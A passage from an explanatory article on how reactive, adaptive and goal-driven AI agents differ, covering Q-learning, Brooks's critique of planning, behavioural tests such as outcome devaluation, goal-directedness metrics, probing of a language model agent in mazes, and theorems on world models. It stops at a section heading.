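# Goal-driven AI agents: how they plan, how they differ from reactive and adaptive agents, and what can go wrong

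## Reactive, adaptive and goal-driven agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions that affect it. Examples include thermostats, chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that book travel or repair software. A reactive agent chooses each action by applying fixed rules to its current input. An adaptive agent changes how it chooses in response to feedback. A goal-driven agent predicts the outcomes of different courses of action and follows the one whose predicted outcome best meets its objective.

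Researchers have argued about these designs for decades. Planning programs dominated robotics research in the 1970s, until a group of roboticists in the mid-1980s claimed that planning was mostly unnecessary and built machines to demonstrate this. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, later produced agents that didn't fit neatly into either camp, and language models have made the distinction even less clear. The differences matter because they determine what an agent does when its surroundings or instructions change.

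### What an agent consists of

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors or a screen. They count even a clock, which senses nothing and always moves its hands. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, require an agent to work without direct human intervention, communicate with other agents, respond promptly to changes, and take the initiative in pursuing goals. The broad definition is better for comparing designs because the narrow one makes goal pursuit part of the meaning of "agent".

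Suppose a hospital robot must carry medicine from the pharmacy to ward 4. Its environment is the hospital. A **state**, *s*, is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, whether it has the medicine and which corridors are clear. An **action**, *a*, is a move to a neighbouring place. The **transition function**, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A **reward**, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to that step, such as −1 for every move and +10 for a delivery. The robot can't always see the whole state (a trolley may be round the corner), so its **policy**, π, is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action.

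The objective and the world model are easy to confuse with parts of that list. The **objective** is what someone has assigned the agent to achieve, in the form of a goal state, a reward function or an instruction in words. The **world model** is what the agent uses to predict how its actions change the environment. The transition function describes how the hospital really behaves, and the robot's world model may be wrong about this.

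An agent can serve a goal without representing it. A University of Oxford course page, *System and agents*, gives the example of a vacuuming robot that cleans a room although nothing in its program represents a clean room. The designer had the goal in mind and chose simple movements that achieve it.

Russell and Norvig point out that a table listing an action for every possible sequence of observations could, in principle, describe any agent. They estimate that the table for an agent that only plays chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, so a designer needs a more compact way to produce the right behaviour. Rules, learning and planning are three candidates.

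### One robot, built three ways

Suppose the hospital floor has six places. The north corridor leads from the pharmacy straight to ward 4, so that route takes two moves. The south corridor leads from the pharmacy to a lift lobby, which opens onto both ward 4 and ward 7, so the southern route to ward 4 takes three moves.

The reactive version of the robot runs on a handful of if-then rules:

- If in the pharmacy with medicine, enter the north corridor.
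- If in the north corridor with a clear way ahead, go on to ward 4.
- If something blocks the way ahead, go back.
- If in ward 4, hand over the medicine.

The adaptive version uses Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It stores a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state. The number is a value estimate: a guess at the total reward to come if the robot takes that action now and acts well afterwards. After each move the program applies this update:

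Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received and *s′* is the new state. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which combines *r* with the best value available from *s′*.

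Every entry starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. On the first trip north, entering the corridor earns −1, so that entry falls to −0.5. The move into the ward earns 10 − 1 = 9, so its entry rises to 4.5. On a second trip, the corridor entry rises to 1.5 because the update carries some of the delivery's value back one step. After enough practice all over the floor, the pharmacy entries settle at 8 for north and 7 for south, so the robot goes north without using a map.

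The goal-driven version has a map, which is its world model, and a goal state, which is medicine in ward 4. It lists the routes, counts two moves for the northern route and three for the southern, and chooses the northern route as its plan.

On a normal day, all three robots make the same trip. Suppose a trolley blocks the far end of the north corridor. The rule-based robot enters, reaches the trolley, backs out to the pharmacy, then follows its first rule and enters the corridor again. It repeats this until a porter moves the trolley or its battery runs out.

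The Q-learner does better, but it adapts slowly. In this example, it always takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties in favour of its usual route. Pushing the trolley starts with a value of 9 and loses half a point with each failure. Turning back has a value of 7, so the robot pushes five times before it gives up. Back in the pharmacy, going north still has a value of 8 and going south has a value of 7, so the robot goes north twice more before it takes the south corridor. It delivers the medicine on its fifteenth move. On the next delivery, it takes the south corridor straight away.

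The planner runs into the trolley once, deletes the blocked link from its map, recomputes its route, and delivers on the sixth move. If someone had reported the trolley beforehand, the planner would have needed three moves. This assumes its program checks whether each step worked. Without that check, it would keep pushing against the trolley.

If the corridor is then cleared and the medicine has to go to ward 7 instead, the rule-based robot still goes to ward 4. So does the Q-learner, because its values summarise the rewards of past trips to ward 4 and contain nothing about how the corridors connect. It has to find the new reward by chance and overwrite the old values trip by trip. The planner needs only its goal changed, and it finds the three-move route through the lobby before it starts moving.

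A designer could write the reactive robot rules for every ward, or include the destination in the Q-learner's state and train it on every ward in advance. Either robot would then reach ward 7 at the first attempt. One success after a change therefore doesn't prove that an agent plans, and experimenters need stronger tests to tell the designs apart. The planner also depends on an accurate map. If builders have bricked up a door that is still on the map, it will plan a route through that door.

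### Classes of agent

Russell and Norvig sort agent programs into five classes, and versions of the hospital robot illustrate most of them. The rule-based version is a *simple reflex* agent, which acts on the current observation alone. Endless shuttling is a typical failure for such an agent. A *model-based reflex* agent also keeps a record of things it can't currently sense. If the robot could record that a trolley blocks the north corridor, one extra rule ("if the record shows a trolley, go south") would end the shuttling. The robot would then have a model of sorts, but it would still be following rules without comparing possible futures.

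The planner is a *goal-based* agent. Its goal, getting the medicine to the ward, is either met or not. A *utility-based* agent instead uses a number for how good each outcome is, so it can weigh a faster route against the risk of bumping into a patient. When outcomes are uncertain, it multiplies each number by the outcome's probability and adds them up to get the expected utility. A *learning* agent is one of the other four plus a component that changes it based on results, so it isn't a further step in the same sequence.

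Wooldridge makes a simpler distinction, between reactive and deliberative agents. Wooldridge's lecture slides, *Intelligent Agents*, define a deliberative agent as one that contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and makes its decisions by symbolic reasoning. Wooldridge and Jennings define a reactive architecture as one that has no central symbolic model and does no complex symbolic reasoning. That definition made sense in 1995, but taken literally it would classify a program that uses a neural network to predict thousands of futures as reactive, which is surely not what anyone wants. "Goal-driven" is a wider term than "deliberative" because it covers any agent that compares predicted results with an objective, whatever form it stores its predictions in.

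### Brooks's case against plans

Planning worked badly on the real robots of the early 1980s. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the standard design of the period, sense-plan-act, in which sensors fed a world model, a planner turned the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carried it out. Information flowed only in this direction. The world could change while the planner was still computing, and when one step went wrong, the robot carried on with the rest of the plan. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

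STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, took a symbolic description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions with the conditions each one needs and the effects it has. It then searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, it proved ineffective on problems of even moderate complexity, and theoretical results by David Chapman in the mid-1980s indicated that more refined planners would also be unusable when time is short.

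Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that robots could do without planners. *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do* (Brooks, 1987) starts from a single plan step, "move from A to B". A planner would issue that step and leave the details to other software. On a physical robot, that software turned out to need a planner too, to find a path round the furniture, and sometimes another to work out how to accelerate the motors. At the lowest level, a plain program drove the machine without planning. Brooks saw no principled level at which planning had to start, so he proposed using such programs at higher levels too, until they replaced every planner. To get from A to B, one process can move the robot towards B while others steer it away from obstacles, without any part of the machine storing a route.

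Brooks could point to Marc Raibert's hopping robots as a working example. They ran by correcting hopping height, forward speed and body orientation separately, with no plan for where the foot should land. Brooks's own design, the subsumption architecture, stacks simple behaviours in layers, each a small network of finite-state machines (devices that switch between a few fixed conditions). The layers combine only by letting a signal from one override a signal on a wire in another.

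A hospital robot built on this pattern might have one layer that avoids collisions and another that heads for a radio beacon on the ward door. It would steer round a trolley that half fills the corridor, and moving the beacon to ward 7 would redirect it there. But it would get stuck if a trolley blocked the whole corridor, because the way to the beacon leads straight into the trolley.

In a later clarification, quoted in the 2020 retrospective *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks allows partial models of the world inside a robot but still rejects explicit representations of goals.

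The planners' sharpest reply was a counting argument against "universal plans", fixed functions that give an immediate action for every possible situation. An agent with *n* independent yes-or-no sensors has 2ⁿ possible situations to cover. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) compared the number of possible universal plans with the number of circuits that can be built from a given number of logic gates, and found that a typical plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates. A typical plan for a hospital robot with 30 such sensors would need about a billion. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to do some of its thinking at the time of action, though he granted that quick, approximate reactions suit tasks like locomotion.

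The mathematics is correct, but it applies to the typical function, and useful robots may need functions that are far from typical. Corridors, for example, have a regular structure that a random table lacks. Ginsberg noticed that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so the same argument counts against planning too. He defended planning with the intuition that machines, like people, can figure out what to do. He also offered a test case that he thought infeasible for universal plans: stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", with more than 9! (362,880) possible arrangements. Chapman's reply in the same issue, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, describes Blockhead, a program that solves this problem efficiently without a classical planner.

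Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, made a more useful objection, because it says where reaction should fail. Reacting works when the cues available now are enough to choose a move that won't spoil things later. A jigsaw puzzle is like that: a piece fits or it doesn't, and a correct piece never blocks another. Making tea for guests is not, since the number of cups depends on people who are in another room. Kirsh listed the kinds of task that break the condition:

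- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one must predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- taking advice or following a new recipe
- problem solving, such as making room in a full refrigerator
- creative activity, including much of language

The hospital robot's choice of corridor belongs with these. Nothing visible from the pharmacy door reveals a trolley at the far end.

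Brooks had wanted to settle the dispute by building both kinds of robot and seeing which worked better. Gat reports that subsumption robots were much better at moving about without collisions. The most ambitious, Herbert, looked for soda cans in an office and brought them back, but there is no record that it ever completed the whole task flawlessly, and no later subsumption robot matched its abilities. Two other layered robots, Tooth and Rocky III, fetched objects reliably over dozens of trials but, as in the ward 7 problem, nobody could give them a different task without rewriting the control program.

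At least three groups then arrived at much the same design, with a fast reactive controller at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer between them that decides which reactive behaviour should run. Gat built one of these systems, so this history is not neutral, but the fact that several teams converged on the design is good evidence for it. Reactive control was enough for steering round furniture, but the reactive camp was wrong to do without plans altogether.

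### Two separate questions

That dispute was about looking ahead, but agents also differ in whether they learn, and an agent can do either without the other. Herbert did neither. STRIPS looked ahead with a fixed procedure. DQN, which DeepMind trained to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score, learned from reward to estimate Q-values with a neural network, but never simulated a future move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches through future positions and also improves by playing against itself.

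| | Does not look ahead | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy stays fixed** | Herbert (reactive) | STRIPS (goal-driven) |
| **Policy changes with feedback** | DQN in training (adaptive) | AlphaZero in training (adaptive and goal-driven) |

The table lists DQN and AlphaZero as "in training" because they stop learning once their engineers freeze their networks. DQN then moves up a row and becomes a reactive agent with very complicated rules. AlphaZero also moves up a row, but it still searches through possible moves.

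A Q-value estimates future reward, but DQN learns that estimate from earlier experience instead of looking ahead when it chooses an action. The hospital Q-learner had a good value for the south corridor but could not use it to calculate the corridor's value on the way to ward 7.

Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) classify agents differently in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*. They call any autonomous agent that works towards given or self-generated goals "goal-driven", and divide such agents into deliberative, reactive and hybrid. They class model-free reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, as reactive because it uses no world model. This is correct as far as looking ahead is concerned, but it groups the robot that eventually found its way round the trolley with the one that never would.

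### Language-model agents

In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Etzioni argued that research on complete agents did not require robots, and that operating systems and databases could serve as environments. Wooldridge and Jennings describe an early "softbot" that worked in such an environment. Its effectors were Unix commands that move or compress files, and its sensors were commands that list a directory. Many language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 work in the same kinds of environments, with a language model in place of the planner.

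Such an agent is a language model running in a loop. Shunyu Yao and colleagues set out the basic pattern in 2022 under the name ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes out its reasoning about the task, then issues an action, such as a search query or a command to a tool. Ordinary software executes the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the text the model reads in the next round. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat agents trained with imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

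If such a model controlled the hospital robot and were told to take the medicine to ward 7, it might write that the ward is off the lift lobby, call a navigation tool, receive a report that something blocks the south corridor, and work out a route through ward 4. A one-sentence instruction is enough to change the destination.

Where this agent belongs in the table depends on how its operators run it. If they ask the model for an immediate command after each sensor reading, with no reasoning and no record of earlier steps, the agent is reactive from the outside, although a large network may look ahead internally without showing this in its text. If they have the model write out several routes, predict the outcome of each and choose between them, the agent is goal-driven, provided the written comparison actually guides the choice. The ReAct loop allows this but doesn't guarantee it, because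 the reasoning may only describe the last observation, without predicting anything.

Whether the agent learns is just as open a question. In most deployments, the model's weights stay fixed while it works. The model can still respond to a failure earlier in the same task, because the failure is in the text it reads, but it loses that information when the next task starts from a blank context. If the operators let the agent save notes ("avoid the north corridor before nine, the trolleys are out") and load them next time, feedback from Monday's delivery changes Tuesday's route. The agent as a whole is then adaptive, even though nobody has retrained the model.

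## How to tell goal-driven behaviour from reaction and adaptation

Watching the three hospital robots only on normal days wouldn't show which one had worked out its route and which was repeating a trained habit. To find out, an experimenter has to make a change that would matter to a planner and that the agent hasn't practised handling, then see whether its behaviour changes.

### Outcome devaluation

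Psychologists had this problem with rats long before anyone had it with software. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it. Or food may have followed pressing so many times that the sight of the lever is enough to set off the movement. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated the two explanations with a procedure known as **outcome devaluation**:

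1. The rat learns to press a lever for a particular kind of food pellet.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the pellets and then receives an injection that makes it ill, until it refuses them.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now delivers nothing.

The last step must omit the pellets. If pressing still produced food, the rat could learn directly that pressing leads to something nasty, and even a pure habit would fade. When no food comes, the rat has reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

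Adams and Dickinson's rats did press less. In 1982, Adams found that this result depended on practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The same lever press had changed from a goal-driven action into a habit. This shift is harder to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

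The test works on the hospital robots too. Suppose ward 4 has closed, and a delivery there now scores −10 points instead of 10. Engineers carry the Q-learner to the north corridor and let it make the last move into the ward five times. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of that move falls from 9 to about −10. Then they put the robot back in the pharmacy, and it sets off north because the pharmacy entry in its table still has its old value of 8. The rule-based robot also goes north, since its rules contain no values. A planner that adds up the rewards along each route gets −12 for the north and −13 for the south, so it stays where it is. Only the first move is useful evidence, because the Q-learner starts correcting its table once it moves.

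### The two-step task

An aversion to food is hard to undo, so this version of the test yields about one result per animal. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task that tests for the same thing in people over many trials. The player chooses between two symbols, left and right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. On either screen, the player picks one of two further symbols, which may pay out money. The chances of a payout drift slowly, so the player always has something to learn.

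Suppose the player picks left, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A habitual agent repeats whatever came before a reward, so it picks left again. A planning agent that knows the 70/30 split works out that the blue screen is worth reaching and that right is more likely to lead there, so it switches to right.

| After choosing left | Habitual agent tends to choose | Planning agent tends to choose |
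|---|---|---|
| Pink screen (common), win | Left | Left |
| Pink screen (common), no win | Right | Right |
| Blue screen (rare), win | Left | Right |
| Blue screen (rare), no win | Right | Left |

Daw's players showed a mixture of the two patterns, but later studies found that the test can overstate or understate planning. Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that an agent with enough practice could learn a fixed rule that looks like planning, such as "if the last win was on blue, choose right". Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people given better instructions behaved almost entirely like planners, so some of the apparent habit may have been confusion about the game.

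### Changing what actions do

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth, but an experimenter can instead change which actions lead to it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This is much narrower than Russell and Norvig's definition, under which even a clock is an agent. It also excludes things that serve a purpose only by luck, such as a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water optimally, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

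Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, these two results swap. A mouse that knows about the ice and wants the cheese should then choose left, even though the cheese is still more likely to be on the right. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about the ice through repeated trials, so learning counts as a way of adapting.

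A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when considered together. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained reinforcement-learning policies the same way. The frozen policy fails, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

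Suppose, in the hospital, someone crosses two wires at the pharmacy, so that the "north" command sends a robot into the south corridor and the other way round:

- The rule-based robot ends up in the south corridor, has no rule for it, and stops.
- A Q-learner with a frozen table still delivers, because the table covers the south corridor, but it takes the longer route every day.
- A Q-learner that is still learning lowers its value for "north" over several trips and eventually changes command.
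- The planner changes command on its next trip, provided that it corrects its map.

The last two robots both count as agents under the definition, which separates systems that adapt from those that don't but doesn't distinguish adaptive agents from goal-driven ones. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to check whether the agent adjusts before it has practised under the new conditions, as in a devaluation test.

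If the creation process counts as part of the system, a doorstop and its manufacturer would also pass the test, so the result depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Still, it is useful to know that a thermostat gets its apparent purpose from its designers, because they won't be there to adjust it when the heater changes.

### Two ways to put a number on it

These tests give yes-or-no answers. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a score instead. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us to predict its behaviour. Their method takes a candidate utility function and assumes that the system chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

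exp(β × expected utility of *a*)

Here β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and at large β it almost always takes the best action. The method finds the β that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is how much better this prediction is than random guessing, measured in average log-probability.

If a mouse heads towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its utility is +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, the best fit is β = ln 2. The model then gives the two directions probabilities of 80% and 20%, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between the two directions gets ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour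 perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards zero as they made a policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, using an optimal policy for each size, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

A habit and a plan that produce the same actions get the same score. The rule-based robot and the planner always go north from the pharmacy, so both score 0.69 for that choice. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score covers only the conditions under which the system was observed, and they suggest adding changes of the kind Kenton and colleagues use. The score also depends on which variables the observer picks. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as taking the actions it takes, which makes the measure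 uninformative about a language model's output text.

A low score can also come from a system that is bad at its task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this effect by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance its abilities allow − random performance)

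A GD of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has random error. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured equally carefully during the full task. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulation gives 18 cm and the model's own towers average 17 cm, then GD is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 2/3.

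Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then used the numbers it had. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't bring scores up to 1. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models that newer ones have long since replaced, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

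The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a real difference between them. But it assumes that a small task demands less persistence than a large one, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers could lose points for pursuing that other goal. A high score also doesn't show that a model plans, since a model acting from good enough habits would use every ability it has too.

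### A language model in a maze

Behavioural tests examine only what an agent does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examined the internal representations of its agent, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a square grid showing walls, its own position and a goal, reasoned in words, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and from open floors to mazes with no loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, ran the model ten times on each grid, and compared its steps with the shortest paths.

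The agent's steps were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Every step was optimal on open floors, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against the agent relying on the simplest kind of habit, such as a preference for moving right.

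The researchers then added keys. In one maze a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. In another they removed the door and left the key where it was. A third maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them.

| Maze | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for the door | 100% | 100% |
| Key useless, no door | 98.9% | 17% |
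| Two equal routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |

Removing the door is rather like devaluing a food pellet, because the key becomes useless. An agent with a fixed habit of collecting keys would pick it up every time, while a perfect planner would pick it up only when it lay on a shortest path. The model's 17% is much closer to the planner's rate. But 75% of its wrong steps in that maze led towards the key. In the maze with two routes, it reached the goal less often than in an identical maze without a key, where it succeeded in 75.5% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games in its training data that keys mean progress, and that this association competed with the instruction in the prompt. If so, the perfect result in the locked maze may be partly due to the same association.

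The researchers trained **probes**, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what each cell of the grid contained. It was right for about 70% of cells, and up to 75.7% on 11×11 grids, where a simpler linear probe reached only 39.1%. The resulting map usually placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area, within two steps of their true positions on average, but it missed much of the wall layout.

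If the model had planned on an imprecise map, some of its wrong steps should be optimal on that map. On average, 57.9% of them were optimal on the map that the probe had decoded. This suggests that the model planned on such a map, but some steps would match by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good on an open floor. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's steps somewhat better than the decoded map did, perhaps because the probe had to output a single cell for each position.

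Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once from the model's activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model had written any reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards. However, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases using the earlier activity, and in fewer using the later activity. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues interpret these changes as a shift from the overall layout towards the immediate step.

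The model's activity clearly contains something about later moves, because random guessing would get five moves right only about 0.1% of the time. But routes through a grid often continue in the same direction, so a probe that detected only the general direction of the goal would also beat random guessing. It is also unclear whether the model uses this information. When the researchers altered the internal activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, at the grid text or just before the answer. Altering a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect.

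GPT-OSS-20B did badly when fog hid the parts of the grid that it hadn't visited. It retraced its steps for no reason and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, did the same. Both models' written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. Overall, the study makes a fair case that GPT-OSS-20B pursued the goal it was given and had a rough internal map, but a weaker case that it chose its steps by looking ahead.

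### What competence implies about world models

Probes have to be fitted to one network at a time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead prove what any sufficiently competent agent must have learned, whatever its design. Their assumptions are as follows:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one.
- The transition probabilities never change.
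- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other eventually.
- The agent takes a goal and the history so far, and chooses an action without randomness.

A goal can be a single condition, such as "reach the lobby eventually" or "be in ward 7 at the next step". It can also be a sequence of these, or several sequences joined by "or". The depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's regret δ limits how far it falls short: for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance possible. Under these conditions, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

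|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a lift button opens the doors 80% of the time. An experimenter gives a robot a choice of two goals: press the button on ten visits and have the doors open at most *r* times, or press it on ten visits and have them open more than *r* times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen. The robot can't influence the doors, so its best choice is the likelier goal. The chance of at most seven openings is 32%, and the chance of at most eight is 62%. An optimal robot therefore switches goals when *r* reaches 8, and the experimenter estimates the probability of the doors opening as 8/10, or 0.8. A less optimal robot with δ = 0.5 could wait until *r* = 9, because at *r* = 8 the less likely goal is still more than half as likely as the other.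 The estimate could then be 0.9.

A goal that requires more visits is deeper and gives a more precise estimate. For a transition with probability 0.8, the error for a perfect agent is at most 0.18 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. If the depth-101 agent reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the limit rises back to 0.18. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

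By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that optimizes only for the next step put no limit on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that is. It makes the same choice whether two actions' chances of success are 60% and 50% or 90% and 10%.

In tests on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error still shrank at about the predicted rate, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth.

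The result counts against Brooks's hope that robots could do without models of the world, at least for robots that must handle many long tasks. But it doesn't show that such robots plan. An experimenter can calculate a world model from an agent's answers even if the agent never runs that model forward. A network that responds instantly, without simulating the future, could meet the theorem's conditions as well as a search program could. The theorem is therefore evidence about what an agent knows, and an experimenter who wants to study how it chooses can use devaluation or the two-step task.

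An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), shows that an agent which adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, one that represents which variables influence which. This fits the definition of Kenton and colleagues, in which adapting to changes is what makes something an agent. However, the proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying images, so it doesn't apply to the hospital robot.

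*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that may choose at random and may see only part of the state. The extended result has a looser error bound and requires a regret below ½, because an agent allowed a regret of ½ could toss a coin between the two bets every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents without randomness, bets between just two sequences are enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

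The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. There is also no time limit, so after the first move the agent can wander at random and will still complete the required visits. Only the first move shows what the agent knows. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

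### What behaviour leaves open

These theorems assume that the experimenter can set many different goals. An observer of a deployed system can usually only watch it do one job. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much that observer can predict. They generously assume that the system chooses the best action according to its world model, and that this model is exactly right about the effect of every action in the environment where it trained.

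Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the result. Now some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything anyone could have observed before, but disagree about these patients:

| Chance of a good result | Earlier patients, either model | Patients on the second drug, model A | Patients on the second drug, model B |
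|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with model A keeps prescribing treatment 1, while a system with model B switches to treatment 0. An observer can't tell from the earlier records which model a system has, however many records there are. Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a change like this. Roughly, it helps if the new condition was already common in the earlier data. In the example, two patients in five had healthy blood pressure without the drug, which isn't enough to rule out either treatment.

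Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze without cheese, where searching for cheese and wandering about look the same. Another replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These examples only slightly weaken the case for measurement, because MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero to a goal that the system can't affect, and warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean the goal is absent.

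Their example of two mice racing for the same cheese raises a more serious problem, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If one of two hospital robots waits outside the north corridor, it may have given up on its delivery or be letting the other robot pass. Methods exist for analysing such situations, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

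The hardest problem is deciding how finely to describe a goal. "Medicine in ward 4", "medicine in ward 4 by the north corridor" and "medicine in ward 4 before noon" all fit the same behaviour on an ordinary morning. Blocking the north corridor would distinguish the first goal from the second, and a late start would distinguish the first from the third, but one more condition can always be added. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that no experiment can test every possible description. Their conclusion is still too strong, because an experimenter who has named two candidate goals can often change the situation so that they require different actions, and others can repeat that test.

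## Scoring strategies against an assigned objective

A planner that has found several routes to ward 4 needs a rule for ranking them. The rule comes from the objective, and some kinds of objective contain much less information than others.

### Forms an objective can take

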